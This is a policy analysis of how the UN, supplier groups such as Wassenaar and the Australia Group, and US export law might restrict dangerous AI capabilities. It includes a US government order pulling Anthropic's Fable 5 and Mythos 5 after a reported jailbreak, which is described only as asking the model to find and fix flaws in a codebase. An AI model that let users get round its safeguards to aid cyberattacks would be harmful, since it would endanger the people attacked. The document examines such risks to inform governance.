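The Council has so far discussed AI in more general terms. It held its first formal meeting on the subject in July 2023, under Britain's presidency. According to the United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, the briefers were Guterres, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Clark said governments could not leave AI development solely to private companies and should invest in reliable ways to evaluate AI systems. Guterres welcomed calls for a new UN body but warned that powerful models were already widely available and that AI tools could move around the world leaving very little trace. China called AI a double-edged sword and wanted ethics to come first. The United States warned against using AI to censor or repress people.

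US Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired the December 2024 meeting, at which Guterres, LeCun and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li spoke. Blinken said that attackers could use AI for destructive cyberattacks that were hard to trace, and he urged states to reject malicious use by any actor. The measures he described were voluntary company commitments and a new network of national AI safety institutes. Russia warned against imposing Western-led rules. Ecuador raised misuse by non-state actors, but its examples were recruitment, coordination and incitement rather than help with making weapons.

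In September 2025, Greek Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis asked the Council to "rise to the occasion" on AI as it once had on nuclear weapons. Others had smaller ambitions. Timothy Kabba, Sierra Leone's foreign minister, wanted the Council to encourage good practice in peace operations and promote human control over military uses of AI, according to an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV. British Deputy Prime Minister David Lammy warned of miscalculation and unintended escalation.

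The meeting France convened on 23 September 2026 came closest to the subject of dangerous capabilities. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, both asked for international cooperation. Delangue described the attack on his company. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian AI researcher, told members they faced a threat that "none can contain alone". White House science adviser Michael Kratsios replied for the United States that the Council and similar bodies should be sharing best practices, "not establishing a global regulatory scheme". A day earlier, President Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

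China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. According to the Russian technology outlet CNews, in *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), he also suggested that some major powers wanted to keep their technological superiority through monopoly and "digital hegemony".

Latvia's theme for 24 November 2026 was broader, covering how to resolve conflicts during rapid technological change. Guterres warned of an "uncontrolled race" over AI and of autonomous military capabilities reaching armed groups. India's ambassador called the potential misuse of AI by terrorists and other non-state actors "a matter of grave concern" (ETV Bharat, *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts*, 2026). In 2004, India was among the sharpest critics of the Council's lawmaking, so despite this concern it might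 not accept the same remedy.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, defended every state's right to use technology for peaceful purposes and opposed technological barriers and an overly broad idea of national security, according to El Balad's *الصين*. Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, said that the foundations of international security, including the UN Charter, were as relevant as ever, according to TASS's *Pillars of international security remain relevant despite technological changes*. Neither statement rules out a resolution against misuse by non-state actors, but China's objection to technological barriers would apply directly to any text that restricted who could obtain a model.

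None of the press accounts of these five meetings mentions a draft resolution on AI. The Council did adopt a related resolution on 19 October 2026, about the effect of digital technology on children in armed conflict. El Balad's *مجلس الأمن يعتمد قرارا لحماية الأطفال في النزاعات المسلحة* reported that Greece drafted it and that the vote was unanimous. The resolution urges states to do more to meet their existing legal duties and encourages them to consider partnerships with technology companies. Even so, members negotiated for several months over its scope, its cost and the nature of cooperation with those companies. A binding resolution on how the same companies must store their most valuable product would be much harder to agree on.

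### Would the permanent members accept it?

A Chapter VII resolution needs nine of the Council's 15 votes, and any permanent member can veto it. In 2004, all five permanent members already had nuclear weapons, and keeping them from terrorists put little burden on their industries. An AI resolution would regulate the leading developers, most of which are American or Chinese. The United States and China would each be agreeing to impose duties on its own companies without knowing whether the other was enforcing them.

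The United States and China share some interest in stopping non-state actors. Before President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides had discussed a way to communicate about AI agents running out of control and cyberattacks by non-state actors. On 25 September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for communicating about incidents. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue would meet by November. The White House document did not specify how the channel would work, which agencies would run it or what incidents would trigger its use, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026).

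Later statements have added a little detail. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump announced the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he did not detail the guardrails or say when the two sides would negotiate them.

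Bessent described one more specific agreement, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This rule would apply to armed forces and would not affect who can obtain a model. None of these accounts describes a formal session of the dialogue. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

These talks do not show that Washington has softened towards the UN. Trump's phrase "the two of us" is consistent with his rejection of global regulation, because a bilateral understanding leaves him free to choose the terms and abandon them later. The incident channel also does not restrict anyone's access to a model, since one government would use it to warn the other after something had gone wrong. It might still help a future resolution indirectly, because both countries would have to require their companies to report incidents and would have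 to agree on what counts as serious. Clause 5 of the illustrative text depends on both steps.

Mutual suspicion limits how far the United States and China will go. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected. Bessent then said that an American technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If Washington regards China's own models as part of the danger, a resolution aimed only at non-state actors will not address its main worry. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the limit of what the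 relationship allows.

The leaders of China, Russia and the United States also issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen, which Xinhua published in full as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). It commits them to a dialogue on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and to reforming the UN so that it responds better to global challenges. It does not mention AI. These three permanent members therefore still seem to share the interest behind Resolution 1540 when it comes to nuclear weapons, but they have not extended it to AI in a joint text.

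A binding AI resolution is unlikely while these positions hold. If one does come, the United States and China will probably agree on a text between themselves first, much as the United States began by negotiating Resolution 1540 with the other permanent members. A major attack by a non-state actor could speed this up, as the attacks of September 2001 did for Resolution 1373.

### What the General Assembly can do

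Every UN member has a vote in the General Assembly and none has a veto, so the Assembly avoids the complaint that India and others made in 2004 about 15 states legislating for everyone. However, the Charter mostly gives the Assembly power to discuss and recommend. Article 25 commits members to carry out the Security Council's decisions, but not the Assembly's, whose resolutions bind them only on internal matters such as the UN's budget. A state can vote for an Assembly resolution on AI and then ignore it without breaking the Charter.

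In August 2025, the Assembly created two bodies on AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 seats for experts. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing country, and Bengio became one of the two. Commentators have compared the panel with the UN's climate change panel. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments and others to discuss cooperation, with formal meetings scheduled for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Isabella Wilkinson of Chatham House, a London think tank, called the new bodies "a symbolic triumph" but expected them to be "mostly powerless".

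Wilkinson is right about enforcement, because neither body can order a developer to secure its weights. The panel could still help with the problem in clause 1. Governments cannot agree to restrict a capability until they share an account of what it is and how to test for it. An international panel is better placed to provide that account than an American or Chinese laboratory, whose findings the other country would have reason to doubt.

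Many of the Assembly's members, though, are more concerned with gaining access to AI than with restricting it. In November 2026, its Second Committee, which deals with economic and financial questions, approved a Russian draft resolution by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. According to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), an article by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, the draft opposes a few countries and companies monopolising AI, calls for broader access for developing countries and excludes military uses. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-authored the draft, and Western states opposed it. The full Assembly was due to consider it in December.

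Any of the 79 states that voted in favor could want cheap AI for its hospitals and still want to keep dangerous models from terrorists and other criminals. But a Chapter VII resolution would bind all of them, including the many that have no frontier developer to regulate. Those states would have good reason to ask what access they would get in return for helping to enforce restrictions on technology developed elsewhere.

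## How do supplier groups control dual-use goods without a treaty?

Supplier groups begin with the states that make and sell sensitive technology rather than with all UN members. The four main ones are the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group (for chemical and biological items), the Missile Technology Control Regime, or MTCR, and the Wassenaar Arrangement (for conventional arms and dual-use goods with military uses). None has inspectors or can penalise a member that ignores the rules.

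### From a shared list to a licence

Government experts propose entries for a group's control list, describing goods by measurable properties such as a laser's output power. Members must agree by consensus to add an entry. The Wassenaar Arrangement's founding text, *Initial Elements* (1996), for example, requires consensus for all decisions.

Each government then writes the list into national law. In the United States, the Department of Energy, the Department of Commerce and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission share this job for nuclear goods, according to the commission's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. The UK government's *UK export control list 2025* (2025) puts a code letter under each entry that came from a group, such as "A" for the Australia Group.

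Putting a group's decisions into national law can be slow. Visual Compliance's *Implementation of understandings reached at the 2005, 2012 and 2013 Nuclear Suppliers* shows that a single US rule implemented decisions from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 2005 meeting and from 2013, so some of the 2005 decisions took at least eight years to reach US law. Members also disagree about how closely they must follow a list. According to a footnote in the Wassenaar text, France, Russia and Ukraine regard its dual-use list as a reference to help them select goods for control.

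Once an item is on the national list, an exporter needs a licence to send it abroad. In Britain, any registered exporter can use an open general licence for lower-risk sales. Britain also offers individual licences, which cover a named exporter, recipient and item. Anyone who exports a listed item without a valid licence faces up to ten years in prison, according to National Law Review's *The UK's New Consolidated Dual-Use Open General Export Licence* (2026).

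Refusing an export achieves little if the buyer can get the same item from another country, so members tell one another about refusals. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group and the MTCR also have a "no undercut" policy. According to the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Missile Technology FAQs*, a member that receives notice of a refusal agrees to consult the refusing government before it approves the same or a similar item for the same end user. After consulting, it may still approve the sale.

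Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement promise less. They report individual refusals only for items on a sensitive part of the list, preferably within 30 days and no later than 60, and report other refusals as totals twice a year. If a member licenses a sensitive item that another member refused for essentially the same transaction in the previous three years, it must tell the others within 60 days of the approval, by which time the goods may have left. Members keep these exchanges confidential, so outsiders cannot count how often members undercut one another.

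No list can include everything a weapons programme might use, so governments add catch-all controls. These require a licence for unlisted goods when the exporter knows of a dangerous end use or user, or when an official has told it of one. Under the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015), an exporter needs a licence if its government warns that an unlisted item may be for chemical or biological weapons. An exporter that already knows of such a use must notify the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence.

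The no-undercut policy's weakness is that it does not cover catch-all refusals. Such refusals may rest on intelligence about one buyer, which governments are reluctant to share. The Bureau of Industry and Security notes that many countries consider their partners' refusals in practice, but they have not agreed to consult.

### COCOM and the four groups

During the Cold War, the Western allies had a stricter system, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), which they set up in 1949 to keep strategic technology from the Soviet bloc. Any member could normally veto another member's sale of a listed item to a target country. The allies accepted this because they had a common adversary and depended on the United States for their defence. Even so, in the early 1980s, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine used false licence papers to sell the Soviet Union advanced milling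 machines for making submarine propellers.

COCOM ended in 1994, after its members recognised that a system aimed at the East no longer suited the times, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Transparency & Responsibility since 1996*. Two years later, Russia was among the 33 states that founded Wassenaar, whose members could not veto one another's sales. The same is true of the MTCR, as the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance* points out. Members' vetoes now apply to the control lists instead.

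| Group | Founding event | Members | Items | Rule on refusals | Treaty it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | India's 1974 nuclear test, with plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful use | 48 states | Nuclear material and equipment; nuclear-related dual-use goods | Consult before undercutting | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Australia Group (1985) | Iraq's use of chemical weapons against Iran | 42 countries and the EU | Chemical precursors, pathogens, toxins and related equipment | Consult before undercutting | Chemical and Biological Weapons Conventions |
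| MTCR (1987) | G7 concern about missiles that could carry nuclear weapons | 35 states | Missiles, drones and their components | Consult before undercutting | None |
| Wassenaar Arrangement (1996) | The end of COCOM | 42 states | Conventional arms and dual-use goods | Report refusals; report approvals that undercut them | None |

Supplier groups restrict some goods much more tightly than others. The MTCR's Category I includes complete missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. Members are supposed to approve these exports rarely and never to export the factories that make them. They have more freedom with Category II, which includes many components that also have civilian uses. Each government can change how it interprets the rules without the other members' agreement. In January 2025, President Biden told US agencies to be more flexible about certain Category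 I exports to partners with strong export controls, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New guidance for missile technology exports*.

Of these groups, China belongs only to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and Russia belongs to all but the Australia Group. Non-members sometimes copy the groups' control lists, and Brockmann calls the Australia Group's guidelines and lists "de facto international standards" (*The Australia Group at 40*, 2025, written for a European think-tank network). In 2025, Albania and Montenegro formally declared that they would follow the Australia Group's rules without joining, the first countries to do so since Kazakhstan in 2015.

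### A DNA synthesiser

A DNA synthesiser builds DNA strands with a chosen sequence from chemical ingredients. Researchers use these machines to develop medicines and vaccines, but someone could also use one to make parts of a dangerous virus without ordering them from a company that screens its customers. The Australia Group used to control automated synthesisers that could make continuous strands longer than 1,500 bases, the chemical letters of the genetic code. It has since lowered the threshold to 500 bases, regardless of the machine's error rate. The EU copied the change into its own list, effective 20 November 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026).

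Suppose a German company wants to sell a university abroad a machine that makes chains of 800 bases. Before 20 November, the machine would have been below the length threshold, but exporting it now requires authorisation. If the university is in Canada or Japan, the company can generally use a standing EU authorisation, provided it meets the conditions and the machine is not excluded. Otherwise, the company applies to the German licensing authority and explains who will use the machine and why.

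Under the Australia Group's guidelines, the German officials consider whether the stated use is appropriate, whether any distributor in the chain is credible, and whether another government has refused the university before. They also consider whether the university has diverted earlier purchases and whether it can store the machine securely. They look at the university's country too, including its export controls and any chemical or biological weapons activity. Before approving the sale, they must address the risk of re-export, for example by having the university promise to ask for Germany's consent before passing the machine on.

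If the Dutch authorities had already refused the university a similar machine, Germany would have to consult them first, but it would still make the final decision. The guidelines tell a government to refuse the export if it judges that the buyer intends the item for a weapons programme or that there is a significant risk of diversion, but no other member can overrule its judgement.

A machine that makes only 400-base chains is below the 500-base threshold. Germany could still stop the sale under its catch-all control, but other members would have no duty to consult Germany before selling the university a similar machine. With enough skill, the university could join the shorter pieces together. It could also try a manufacturer in a country outside the group. The threshold is still useful because joining pieces adds work and opportunities for mistakes. But these gaps make the control depend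 heavily on what licensing officers happen to know about the buyer.

### Have the groups slowed weapons programmes?

The effect of these controls is hard to measure because they succeed when a purchase does not happen, and governments keep most refusals confidential. The clearest early evidence comes from a failure in the 1980s, when Iraq bought equipment for its nuclear programme from Western companies. Much of it was dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group did not then control. After inspectors uncovered the programme in 1991, the group agreed on guidelines for dual-use goods, which the International Atomic Energy Agency published in 1992.

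The MTCR had more success with the Condor II, a ballistic missile that Argentina was developing with Egypt and Iraq. Member governments restricted supplies and pressed Argentina to stop, and it abandoned the missile in the early 1990s. Dinshaw Mistry's *Containing Missile Proliferation* (2003) credits the regime with helping to restrain several such programmes, but the regime did not stop North Korea's or Iran's. Argentina's new civilian government also wanted better relations with Washington, so it is hard to tell how much the regime influenced its decision.

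Scholars disagree about how much supply controls affect nuclear programmes. Lisa Langdon Koch argues in *Frustration and Delay* (2019) that these controls slowed programmes even when they did not stop them. R. Scott Kemp is more sceptical. He argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that most states that developed gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, did so with small teams and little foreign help, and that the necessary manufacturing technology has been widely available for decades.

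These views are partly compatible. Controls delay a programme that relies on buying parts, but they do much less against one that can make its own. They also push buyers toward countries with weak laws, and A. Q. Khan's network had centrifuge parts made in Malaysia, which was outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The groups therefore seem to delay determined states and give hesitant ones another reason to stop. The delay is useful only if governments use it, for example to negotiate.

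Members can also weaken their own rules. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Part 1 Guidelines* (2023) generally bar major nuclear exports to a state that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not recognise as a nuclear power unless international inspectors monitor all its nuclear activities. India, whose 1974 nuclear test led to the group's creation, has nuclear weapons and has never joined the treaty. The United States wanted to sell India civilian nuclear technology and asked the group for an exception. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the states that resisted, but all members agreed in September 2008 after heavy American lobbying.

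In return, India promised to separate its civilian reactors from its military ones, open the civilian ones to inspection and continue its voluntary halt to nuclear tests. Supporters argued that this put more of India's nuclear industry under inspection than before. Critics answered that India got the benefits of the treaty without giving up its weapons, and that imported fuel would free its own uranium for making more weapons. Pakistan soon wanted the same treatment. China supplied it with more reactors and claimed that an agreement from before China joined the group in 2004 allowed this, but other members disagreed. The critics' concern about precedent was therefore reasonable, even though inspections in India did expand. Because the exception required no treaty amendment, a powerful state needed only to persuade the group's member governments.

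### Russia and the Wassenaar lists

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the consensus rule has caused the opposite problem, because any member can block a new control. Russia has consistently vetoed additions to the Wassenaar list, according to a law firm's analysis, Akin's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* (2025). In January 2024, the European Commission referred only to reports that Russia had blocked controls on emerging technologies. The discussions are confidential, so outsiders cannot check who blocked what.

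The group still functions, however. After the 2022 plenary, the annual meeting of all members, the chair reported only that work on the lists had "progressed". In 2024, the chair reported that members had "updated and improved" them. The latest plenary met in Vienna on 3 and 4 December 2025. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), members updated entries on lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. They also removed some temperature sensors and underwater vision and light systems that they no longer considered militarily significant. The next plenary is due in December 2026.

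The statement does not mention quantum computers or advanced chips. Akin's claim may be too broad if it means that Russia blocks every change, but members seem to have more trouble agreeing on new strategic technology than on maintaining old entries.

The Australia Group, by comparison, does not include Russia. When it met in Paris in June 2026, its members accused Russia of a historical pattern of disregarding the harm that chemical weapons cause, called on it to meet its treaty obligations and updated their control lists. They also discussed the benefits and risks of AI but announced no control on it (Australia Group, 2026). The list updates suggest that a consensus rule can still work when members share a view of the threat. However, a group without Russia does not restrict what Russia sells.

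### Matching controls outside the groups

In 2024, Wassenaar members that could not get the group to approve new controls began adopting similar national controls in parallel. Britain and France introduced controls on quantum computing and chip technology early that year. In September, the United States issued similar rules, with an exception that allowed exports without individual licences to countries that had adopted equivalent controls. This exception gave other governments a commercial reason to copy the American list.

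The EU can change its common control list only to reflect commitments that its member states have accepted through international groups or treaties. On 23 May 2025, to meet this requirement, the member states confirmed commitments on the items whose adoption had been blocked in the Wassenaar Arrangement. The Commission then put those items in a new "500 series" of EU-only entries. *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025), an article in the trade publication WorldECR, described this as a way to sidestep Russia's veto.

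The 500 series now includes much of the hardware behind frontier AI. The 2025 entries covered chips with a "total processing performance" (a measure of peak computing power) of at least 6,000. The 2026 update, according to the National Law Review, adds data-centre chips that score between 1,600 and 6,000 if they have enough computing power for their size. It also covers more equipment for making advanced chips. Norway, which is outside the EU but follows its list, is likely to make the same changes, according to Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026).

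This approach is faster than waiting for Russia, and it lets governments control goods that a rival wants to keep off the list. It also cuts Russia off from these goods, because EU sanctions ban the sale to Russia of everything on the common list. But matching another country's list does not by itself oblige a government to report the exports it refuses, or to consult before approving an export that another government has refused. The lists can also diverge as each government revises its own. In 2026, the EU dropped its general control on technology for quantum computers while keeping controls on technology for some of their components. A manufacturer selling from several countries then has to check each country's list.

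Governments can also relax controls without asking a supplier group. In June 2026, Britain extended an open licence for dual-use goods to South Korea, Singapore, Chile and Uruguay based on its own risk assessment. It expected the change to save exporters more than 500 applications a year.

### The dispute over intrusion software

The closest precedent for controlling a dangerous AI capability is Wassenaar's attempt to control hacking tools. After the Arab uprisings of 2011, journalists and researchers found that European companies had sold surveillance technology to repressive governments in the Middle East and North Africa. In December 2013, Wassenaar members added systems for monitoring internet traffic and items connected with "intrusion software" to the dual-use list, as the encyclopaedia article *Wassenaar Arrangement* describes.

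To meet the definition of intrusion software, software had to be designed to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. It also had to extract or change data, or alter the normal running of a program so that it would carry out instructions from outside. Members controlled the systems and software for creating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not intrusion software itself. In principle, the controls therefore covered a company selling a spyware platform, but not a traveller who unknowingly carried an infected phone across a border.

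Security researchers objected that the same description fitted their work. Researchers often prove that a flaw is real by writing an exploit, a short program that uses the flaw to make a computer run outside instructions. Explaining that exploit to a software company in another country could count as exporting technology for developing intrusion software. Under US rules, even explaining it to a foreign colleague in the same office could count as an export. Companies that test their clients' networks also use tools that generate and deliver exploits.

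The general exemption for published information made matters worse. A researcher could publish a flaw without a licence, but might need one to report it privately to the company that could fix it. Researchers usually prefer to report privately because this gives the company time to repair the software before attackers learn of the flaw.

The EU added the controls to its list at the end of 2014. When the US Commerce Department proposed its own version in May 2015, it received more than 260 comments, many of them hostile. Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of export licences. Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Japan that year because of the legal uncertainty. The department did not put the proposal into effect, and in 2016 the US government decided to renegotiate the entry itself.

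Changing the text took time because it also required consensus. Members made little progress at the 2016 plenary. The US delegation brought in security specialists, including Katie Moussouris, who had set up programmes that pay researchers for reporting flaws. In December 2017, members agreed on a revision that exempted technology shared for responding to cyber incidents and for "vulnerability disclosure" (reporting a flaw to those responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them). They also narrowed the software entry to tools for the command and control of intrusion software and excluded ordinary software updates. In March 2022, more than eight years after Wassenaar members first agreed to the controls, the United States put them into effect with a further exception for many legitimate cybersecurity exports.

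The members' eventual solution shows that the researchers were right about the original text. The members could not separate attack from defence by describing the code, so they exempted exchanges based on their purpose and who was involved. A licensing officer can apply that test to a report sent to a software company, but it is harder to apply to a general-purpose AI model that both attackers and defenders can use.

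It is less clear whether the controls reduced abuse. Italy withdrew the spyware company Hacking Team's general export licence in 2016, so the company needed individual approval for sales outside the EU. But a licence requirement does not prevent abuse if the government approves the sale. Israel follows the Wassenaar lists, although it is not a member. Its defence ministry licensed NSO Group to export the Pegasus spyware to governments, some of which used it against journalists and activists.

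## Can export controls reach a model used over the internet?

Export law developed around goods, files and technical knowledge that one party passes to another, so it is unclear whether someone abroad who uses a model running on an American company's computers has received an export. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department treated this kind of use as an export and ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use two of its models. Anthropic withdrew both models for all users the same day. The order was effective, but its legal basis was doubtful, and no court has ruled on it.

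### How control lists treat AI

Control lists mostly describe equipment, but they also cover related software and technology. Officials can classify an AI model as either software or technology, as Kolja Brockmann explains in a 2026 analysis for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Software needs an export licence if a list describes its technical features, or if it was specially designed or modified for developing, producing or using a listed item. Technology is the specific information needed for those same tasks, and could conceivably include a trained model. It needs a licence only if it is "required" for a listed item to achieve the performance or functions that put the item on the list.

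A model built for one weapon can meet these tests. Suppose a missile manufacturer trains a model on its own labelled images to help a listed missile distinguish warships from decoys. Because the manufacturer designed the model for the missile, the model probably counts as controlled software. Brockmann notes that many arms producers collect and label their own training data, which makes the purpose of the resulting model easier to establish.

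Export controls usually do not cover a general-purpose model. Such a model might help a missile manufacturer write guidance code, but it also helps people write tax software and translate letters. Its developer did not specially design it for missiles, and the manufacturer could write the code without it.

Other cases fall in between, and Brockmann suggests looking for evidence of purpose at each stage of development. Basic learning algorithms have so many uses that they would rarely count as "required" for a listed item. Training data is better evidence because people select and label it with a goal in mind. By this reasoning, a company that trained a general-purpose model further on missile data might create a version that needs a licence, even though the original does not.

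Export rules also generally exempt software and information in the public domain, so an open-weight model would usually be exempt even if it were as capable as a controlled one. A developer may need a licence to send a file to one foreign customer but does not need one to publish it worldwide. Security researchers had already encountered this oddity in the controls on intrusion software.

Catch-all controls can apply to unlisted models, but in the international standards they mainly cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, their delivery systems, and military uses in countries under a UN arms embargo. A developer that knew a customer wanted its model for nerve-agent research would need a licence. These controls would generally not apply if the customer were a criminal gang planning to attack hospital networks.

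Brockmann proposes clearer national guidance and new export control list entries for specific sensitive systems, such as facial recognition. This would work best for narrow products. He warns that controlling every transfer of a widely useful model would seriously disrupt AI development and trade.

### The 2025 rule on model weights

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration tried to avoid the question of purpose by controlling models according to the computation used to train them. Its AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. The requirement applied worldwide, and officials were to refuse licences by default, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub (2025). The rule also covered some weights produced abroad, on the grounds that many foreign developers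 train their models on chips made with American technology.

The rule applied only to closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) says open weights were exempt because a model is practically impossible to contain once its developer has published it. That is a sensible reason for not trying to control copies, but it does not justify leaving the decision to publish unregulated. A developer that could not get a licence to send its weights to one foreign company could still have released them to everyone.

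The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security confirms in the official notice, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), that the rule "has never been enforced". The rule therefore provides no evidence of whether a computing threshold would have kept dangerous models from anyone.

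### Eighteen days in June

On 2 June 2026, the White House issued an executive order on AI innovation and security. It set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to let the government examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release, mainly for cyber capabilities. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to a legal commentary published by Mondaq. Officials had yet to decide which models would count as "covered frontier models".

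Anthropic was then launching two models. Mythos 5 was the more capable, and Fable 5 was essentially the same system with added safeguards for public use. Anthropic said it had tested those safeguards over the preceding weeks with the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private organisations, for thousands of hours in total.

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, within days of Fable 5's release. He ordered the company not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The order also covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the Mondaq commentary.

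Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality at such short notice, so it disabled both models for all customers, including Americans. It announced this that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed online.

Two weeks of daily talks followed. In a second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick told Anthropic that safeguards were now good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 without a licence. He listed the partners in an annex and extended the exemption to foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), his department had assessed the risk of diversion, and Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for the models. Lutnick did not elaborate on these. Anthropic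 said the approved partners were American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5, the version meant for the public, stayed offline.

On 30 June, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. MeriTalk reported that the company had agreed to strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse and cooperate more widely with the government. Lutnick wrote on X that officials had been working to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026).

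During the shutdown, Anthropic also changed its privacy policy to let it collect information about users' citizenship. If it builds a working nationality check, a future order of this kind could exclude foreigners while Americans keep their access. The government would then have one less domestic reason to lift the order quickly.

The episode also put pressure on companies to follow the executive order's voluntary procedure. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they did not follow the procedure (S&P Global, 2026).

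### What prompted the order?

Lutnick did not explain in his first letter why the restrictions were necessary, and accounts of what prompted them conflict. According to Reddie, an Amazon researcher found a "jailbreak", a way round Fable 5's safeguards, that might help people carry out cyberattacks, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials. Kessler would not confirm or deny Jassy's role. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he told the House committee, and said the government had assessed the risks itself. When asked who did the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body for AI.

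Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company described the technique as asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. The company argued that if the government withdrew every model with this kind of weakness, no frontier developer could release a new one.

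Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, also reports that a security researcher who had seen the original work described it as defensive research and disputed that it was a jailbreak. Hoefer adds that a report based on a single source suggested officials were also worried that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said that nobody in government had raised this concern with the company.

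The factual dispute reflects a disagreement about when a model should be controlled. Hoefer distinguishes between controlling a model because it adds to what an adversary can already get elsewhere and controlling it simply because it has a sensitive capability. Anthropic's defence depends on comparing Fable 5 with other models. If rival models can find the same flaws, taking one offline hurts its users and denies attackers very little. The argument for acting on capability alone is that proof that a model is uniquely dangerous may come too late. But nearly every frontier model has some sensitive capability, so a government that applied this standard consistently would have to control most of them.

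Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.5 is a good answer to the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, but a weaker one to the worry that someone will find a broader bypass, which Anthropic thinks is likely in time. Outsiders cannot tell whether officials had evidence of something worse unless the Commerce Department publishes its evaluation. Hoefer points out that the government can already test what models do with their safeguards removed, but it has no published standard for which test results should lead to which restrictions.

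### Is answering a prompt an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security privately tell a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. He cited two powers. One allows controls where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The other, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

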